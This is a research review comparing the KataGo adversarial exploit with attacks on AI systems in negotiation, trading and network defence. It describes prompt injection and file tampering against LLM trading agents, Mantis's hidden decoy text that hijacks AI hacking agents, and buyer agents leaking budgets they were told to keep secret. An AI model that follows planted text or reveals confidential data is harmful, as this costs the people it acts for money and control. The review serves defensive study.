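Zhu and colleagues mostly measured skill. Both agents in their negotiations knew a product's retail price, but only the seller knew its wholesale cost. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong negotiator and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as weak ones, then compared 39 deals that every pairing had completed. Weak buyers paid a strong seller 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did, while weak sellers accepted prices from a strong buyer that were 7% to 14% lower than a strong seller did.

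Those percentages refer to prices, so the proportional effect on profit is larger. If the seller's cost were 80% of the price two strong agents would have agreed on, a 14% lower price would remove about 70% of the profit. However, the averages come mostly from expensive property, and 39 deals is a small sample.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week in December 2025 buying and selling the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel markets, one of which determined who actually got each item. For the same item, the larger model, Opus 4.5, earned \$2.68 more as a seller than the smaller Haiku 4.5 and paid \$2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was \$12. One broken folding bicycle went for \$65 when Opus sold it and \$38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

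People whose agents did worse generally didn't notice. They rated their deals as fair, on average, as other people rated theirs, and of the 28 who had been represented by each model in turn, 11 preferred the deals Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference. A firm with a better agent could therefore profit steadily from customers with worse ones, without anyone finding a flaw or breaking a rule. This strengthens the claim that people gain by facing a weak agent, but it has little to do with adversarial policies.

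A larger model can trade worse than a smaller one in some markets. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) put agents in a double auction, where buyers and sellers post offers at the same time, as on a stock exchange. By the last of five rounds, agents running GPT-5.4 mini achieved 91% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 67% for the full GPT-5.4. The larger model's agents kept improving their offers by a cent instead of accepting existing ones. Human subjects in a 1962 experiment settled closer to the right price than any of the models did. No attacker took part in the auction, so the agents lost these gains by missing deals, and nobody else collected them.

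Zhu and colleagues also found failures closer to a blind spot. When sellers asked early on about a buyer's budget, many buyer agents revealed it, although they had been instructed not to unless necessary. The sellers then raised their price to match the budget, sometimes above the retail price that both sides could see, and the buyers accepted without objection. Asking about the budget takes no skill. The stronger models tested, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3, never overpaid in this way, so greater ability seemed to remove the flaw, unlike in Go.

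The budget is also data that an attacker can turn into money. Nothing KataGo reveals in a game has value elsewhere, but a shop's customer list may be worth more to a thief than any sale. A valuable prize gives attackers a reason to spend more on searching for a weakness, though it doesn't make one more likely or easier to find. The best protection is to keep the secret from the agent. A buyer with \$1,200 to spend on a \$1,000 product can tell the agent that the budget is \$1,000. That would help even if the seller never asked, because the agents in the study also bargained less hard when they had more money.

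An attacker who meets the same agent repeatedly can learn its habits without training a new model. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) tested this in a simulation where six countries negotiate over tariffs and trade. The learning agent kept notes on how reliable each counterpart was, how readily it made concessions and how past agreements had turned out. Over 20 games against the same fixed opponent, the agent's average economic health score rose from 58.2 to 73.2. Every agent ran GPT-4o-mini, so the improvement didn't come from a better model.

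Not all of the improvement came from learning. A version that forgot everything between games still improved from 58.4 to 65.2, so the notes account for about eight points. The game also isn't zero-sum, and Kong and colleagues' agent may have gained by finding deals that suited both sides. An attacker could still use the same method to look for habits that cost the other side money, and companies often leave a deployed model unchanged for months. To tell whether such an attacker has found a blind spot or is just good at bargaining, the owner can replay its strategy against several other models. If the strategy does badly against most of them, as the Go adversary did against novices, the owner's agent has a specific flaw to repair.

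## Tests in simulated markets and computer networks

Trading firms and companies rarely let researchers attack their working systems, so most tests of the Go result outside board games use simulators or recorded data. A simulator lets an attacker practise freely and makes the victim's losses easy to count, but it can leave out many of a real system's protections and some of its vulnerabilities.

### Orders that mislead price predictors

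A stock exchange publishes its order book, the list of offers to buy and sell at each price, and many trading programs use it to predict prices. An attacker can change these programs' input by placing orders. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how large those orders would have to be to change the predictions in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020). They trained three kinds of model on Nasdaq data from September and October 2019. Each model received one minute of the order book for Ford, General Electric or Nvidia and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or barely move in the next ten seconds. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

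In one version of the attack, the attacker knew the model's weights and could see the whole minute of data in advance. Orders worth about \$24,000, or 0.4% of the shares on the book, cut a neural network's accuracy on Ford from 37% to 7%. Random orders worth more than \$2 million cut it by only about three percentage points. KataGo had the same gap between average-case and worst-case performance. Nvidia was harder to attack because its high share price, about \$180, let the attacker change the order totals only in coarse steps. Accuracy on Nvidia fell by at most eight points.

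Real traders can't see the next minute of trading, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested a fixed sequence of orders, designed using past data and a substitute for the victim's model. On Ford stock, orders amounting to about 1% of the order book pushed models towards the attacker's chosen answer in 10% to 40% of the cases they would otherwise have got right. The 40% figure was for a model the attacker had not used to design the orders. Without the attack, that model was right only about 36% of the time, so the attack spoiled about one in seven of its predictions.

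The average attack cost less than \$1, but this figure excludes fees and doesn't show the risk that the price moves while the attacker holds the shares. A share that typically moves 2% in a trading day moves about 0.1% in a minute, so an attacker left holding \$24,000 of shares for a minute would typically gain or lose about \$24. The simulation also replayed other traders' past orders unchanged, so nobody could respond to the attacker's orders. The models made predictions but didn't trade on them. The study therefore shows that simple models have a weakness that is cheap to trigger, but it doesn't estimate what an attacker could earn.

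### Markets where other traders react

Some researchers fill a simulated market with programmed traders instead of replaying historical market data. Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman built such a model in 2017 to study spoofing. They have also modelled how a manipulator and a detector adapt to each other, according to *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a study of compliance controls for trading agents.

Byrd (2023), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, measured which traders are harmed by spoofing, in which a trader places fake orders. The simulated market had 500 traders who placed random orders, 500 who traded on their own estimates of a share's value, and 10 fast programs that predicted prices from the order book. Byrd simulated 1,160 days, 200 of them without spoofing, and found that the fake orders harmed the 10 programs. The harm grew with the size of the fake orders, up to a limit. A program that ignores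 the order book can't be misled by fake orders, but it also loses any information in the genuine ones.

Byrd later trained a trader by reinforcement learning. *TradeGauntlet* reports that this trader discovered spoofing and that a second program, trained to recognise spoofing, discouraged it. Nobody had asked for a decoy, whereas someone had in the Coscia case.

Simulated traders may not behave like real ones. The simple order book in *TradeGauntlet* doesn't reproduce the statistical patterns of real markets, so its experiments also replay real price histories. Replayed prices are realistic but, unlike simulated traders, can't respond to the attacker. An exploit that works under both methods is more believable than one that works under just one of them.

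### Language models that trade

More recent tests attack trading agents built on language models. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, gave each agent \$5,000 to trade about 100 large Nasdaq shares over one replayed October. One kind of agent chose its own steps and tools. The other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and trade. The researchers then corrupted one part of the system at a time:

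| What the attacker changed | Flexible agent's return, without and with the attack | Fixed-sequence agent's return, without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| News (genuine or fake) | 11.6% → 5.3% | not reported → 5.8% |
| The agent's instructions | 7.8% → 0.9% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
| Its record of past trades | 7.8% → 1.9% | 1.0% → −0.2% |
| The holdings reported to it | 7.8% → 9.8% | 0.9% → −61.0% |

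The last row shows how much the damage can depend on luck. The flexible agent kept reading that it owned none of a certain stock, so it kept buying. Because the price was rising, the attack left the agent richer. The fixed-sequence agent kept reading that it still owned a stock it had already sold, so it kept selling. It ended up with a huge bet that the price would fall and lost about three-fifths of its money.

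Of the four attacks, an outsider could use only fake news. The others require access to the agent's instructions, files or software, and someone with that access might find it simpler to steal from the account. Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed-sequence agent resisted fake news better, but they don't report how that agent performed with genuine news, so the effect of fake news on it is unclear.

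For the flexible agent, fake news lowered the month's return by 6.3 percentage points. With genuine news, its returns had a yearly volatility of about 30%, or roughly 9 points over one month. Both runs used the same share prices, which removes some of the noise, but the agent held different shares in each, and a language model can make different choices when run twice. One month is therefore weak evidence for the size of the effect.

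The test had no trading fees, and trades didn't move prices. Leaving out fees probably understates the harm from the attack on the agent's instructions, because the flexible agent made 391 trades instead of 47 and would have paid a fee on each. Like Goldblum and colleagues, Yan and colleagues measured the victim's losses but not anyone's gains. To profit from fake news, an attacker would have to hold the right shares beforehand, and the agent would have to trade enough to move their price. A \$5,000 account could hardly do that, though thousands of accounts running the same agent might.

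Research on such attacks has since increased. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites work from 2026 on manipulated headlines, automatically generated misinformation and the poisoning of multi-agent trading systems.

### Attackers trained against network defenders

In cybersecurity, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train agents to defend simulated networks. These agents watch for signs of a break-in and can, for example, isolate a machine or restore it to a clean state. Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021), in *Network Defense is Not a Game*, tested defenders in a simulated network of ten machines, and some learned to trap an intruder in a fake network. When the intruder mixed its attack with actions typical of ordinary users, the defender did much worse and the intruder stole its target most of the time.

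At first, scores did not reflect this danger, because researchers often tested defenders against simple attackers. One popular set of tests, the CAGE series of public challenges, runs on a simulator called CybORG. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the attacker in the second challenge had to follow one of three built-in strategies, one of which did nothing.

In *Trident*, the closest network equivalent of the Go attack, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against four defenders in the fourth CAGE challenge and one in another simulator, CyberWheel. A small language model used records of earlier attacks to propose a plan, which a second model turned into a program that attacked the defender. The first model learned from how far each attack got. The attackers saw only what an intruder in the simulator could see, but they could practise against a defender that never changed.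 The team trained a separate attacker for each defender, using three high-end graphics processors.

In the CAGE challenge, a defender loses points when users can't work or an intruder does damage, so a score further below zero is worse. In CyberWheel, defenders score above zero when they do well. The table also includes attackers that Masukawa and colleagues trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without language models:

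| Defender | Standard attacker | Ordinary trained attacker | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, a graph-based network | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL, coordinated by rules | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| H-MARL, with a learned coordinator | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| MARL, five separate agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| CyberWheel's defender | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

The language-model attacker increased the four CAGE defenders' losses about sevenfold on average. The ordinary attacker increased them far less, and one defender did better against it than against the standard attacker. In CyberWheel, both trained attackers wiped out the defender's score, so an attacker didn't need a language model to do this.

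These losses look like KataGo's, but the cause may be different. The adversary that beat KataGo lost to novices, whereas a network attacker that does more damage might simply be a better attacker. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) adjusted the standard attacker by hand, without training or a language model, so that it took control of machines faster and spent more of its time doing damage. This alone lowered KEEP's average score from −187 to −1,116 and rule-coordinated H-MARL's from −136 to −843.

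The trained attacker did almost exactly that much damage to H-MARL. Training helped more against KEEP, although Masukawa and colleagues attacked a copy they had retrained themselves and Rice and colleagues attacked the released one. Much of the sevenfold loss therefore seems to arise because the standard attacker is not very aggressive. The defenders hadn't learned to cope with a determined intruder, which is a real weakness but closer to a lack of skill than to KataGo's blind spot for rings. Running each trained attacker against the other defenders would help to distinguish these two kinds of weakness.

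Even the defenders with the worst scores in the table did far better than one that does nothing, which scores −6,593 according to Rice and colleagues.

*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) found that a defender trained alongside an attacker was better at stopping sophisticated attackers. The Go arms race suggests that such a defender could still lose to an attacker it hadn't trained against. Intruders also acquire new tools, and *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) points out that a defender can learn to resist these tools only after someone has trained an attacker to use them well.

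### Decoys for AI intruders

In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tested whether a defender could use prompt injection to exploit weaknesses in an intruder's AI agent. Their system, Mantis, sets up fake services that look easy to break into. When the agent breaks into one, it receives hidden text meant to send it off course. Depending on the defender's aim, the agent either keeps searching an endless set of fake folders or gives the defender control of the machine it is running on.

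The team tested three publicly available hacking agents, running on 2024 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, against three practice machines that a training site rates as very easy. The agents broke in on 60% to 100% of attempts without Mantis and on less than 3% with it. Mantis achieved its aim in about 95% of runs. Easy machines are a demanding test of the defence because an agent that quickly finds the real flaw may never touch the decoy.

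However, the intruders didn't know about the decoys. Pasquini and colleagues accept that attackers who know about Mantis could tell their agents to avoid its decoys or filter out its messages. They expect the defence to help mainly by forcing intruders to put a person back in charge, which makes attacks slower and more expensive. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested show how far a defence's success rate can fall once attackers adapt.

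Newer models also resist planted text better. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time. That rate isn't directly comparable, because the contestants also had to hide the attack from a user, but a 95% rate against today's best models would be surprising. In CyberWheel, the attacker that Masukawa and colleagues trained learned to give up on a machine after repeated failures, which helped it avoid decoys. Those decoys contained no misleading text, but the result suggests that intruders can learn caution with practice. Mantis was tested on practice machines, so those tests provide no field evidence that decoy text stops real intruders.

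### How close the tests come to Go

| Test | Noise | What the attacker can do | Victim | Supervision | Legal risk outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Very little | Choose among at most 362 moves | Fixed | None | None |
| Goldblum and colleagues | Real price changes, replayed | Place orders at 20 price levels | Fixed | None | High if the orders count as spoofing |
| Byrd | Random orders from simulated traders | Place genuine and fake orders | Programs that respond to orders | A trained detector in later tests | High |
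| Yan and colleagues | One month of real prices | Plant fake news or alter the agent's files and software | Fixed | None | High |
| Masukawa and colleagues | Random events, averaged over hundreds of runs | Combine a short list of attack actions | Fixed | None | High, if the police can reach the attacker |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Little, since a break-in works or fails | Plant text in fake services | Fixed | None | Lower for stalling an intruder than for taking over its machine |

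These tests differ from Go in their noise and in what the attacker can do. But in most of them the victim doesn't change and nobody is watching, the same two conditions that made KataGo easiest to attack. The tests give some evidence that weaknesses exist outside games, but much less about whether an attacker could find and use one while the victim's owner was updating and supervising it.

### What the simulators leave out

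The network attackers could fail thousands of times without setting off any alarms. Such practice makes exploits look easier to find than they would be on a live target, unless the attacker can get a copy of the target to practice on.

Attacks look more profitable in a simulated market that leaves out fees, competing traders and penalties. Suppose a trick gains \$5 each time in a replayed market. If competing traders would take half of that and fees come to \$2, the attacker is left with 50 cents, before any fine. The simulator can still show that a weakness exists, because leaving these things out doesn't change the victim's mistake.

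Limiting the attacker to a short list of actions makes the victim look safer than it is. The standard attacker in the fourth CAGE challenge has nine types of action, but it cannot telephone an employee or buy a stolen password.

Real networks also vary more than a simulator does. Molina-Markham and colleagues argue that defending a network is more like playing a collection of games than a single one, and that the rules of those games are uncertain and may change. A defender that does well in one simulated network may do worse in another, even without a clever opponent, so a defender with a high score may still have weaknesses that an intruder in a different network would easily find.

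Faults in the simulator can bias a result either way. *CybORG++* (2024) describes bugs in the second CAGE challenge that probably influenced defenders' strategies, including one that registered one type of decoy as another. In the fourth challenge, Rice and colleagues found that the simulator silently ignores an order to an agent that is still carrying out its last one. If the ignored order was to restore a machine, the simulator still deducts a point. H-MARL normally avoids this by checking whether its agents are busy. When the researchers switched the check off, the network went through the same steps, but the average score fell from −136 to −282. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the second version defended the network half as well.

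A score can also depend on which copy of a defender the researchers tested. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its training program, and the new copies scored between −317 and −190, while the released copy scored about −191. An attack on one copy is therefore weak evidence of how well the same method would resist attack if another team trained it. This variation is still too small to account for the sevenfold losses.

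There is little field evidence in either area. None of the market experiments took place on a live exchange, and no public case has turned up of someone profiting by training an adversary against a working trading program. Firms have good reason to keep such losses quiet, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that there are none. In the known cases of traders exploiting a trading program, such as Timber Hill's, people found the weakness themselves.

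Rice and colleagues know of no network defence system in real use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning, so there may be no such target to attack yet. Companies do use automatic defences, but these follow fixed rules, such as isolating any machine that shows a known sign of infection. An intruder who knew such a rule might get a healthy server disconnected by faking that sign on it, without training an AI.
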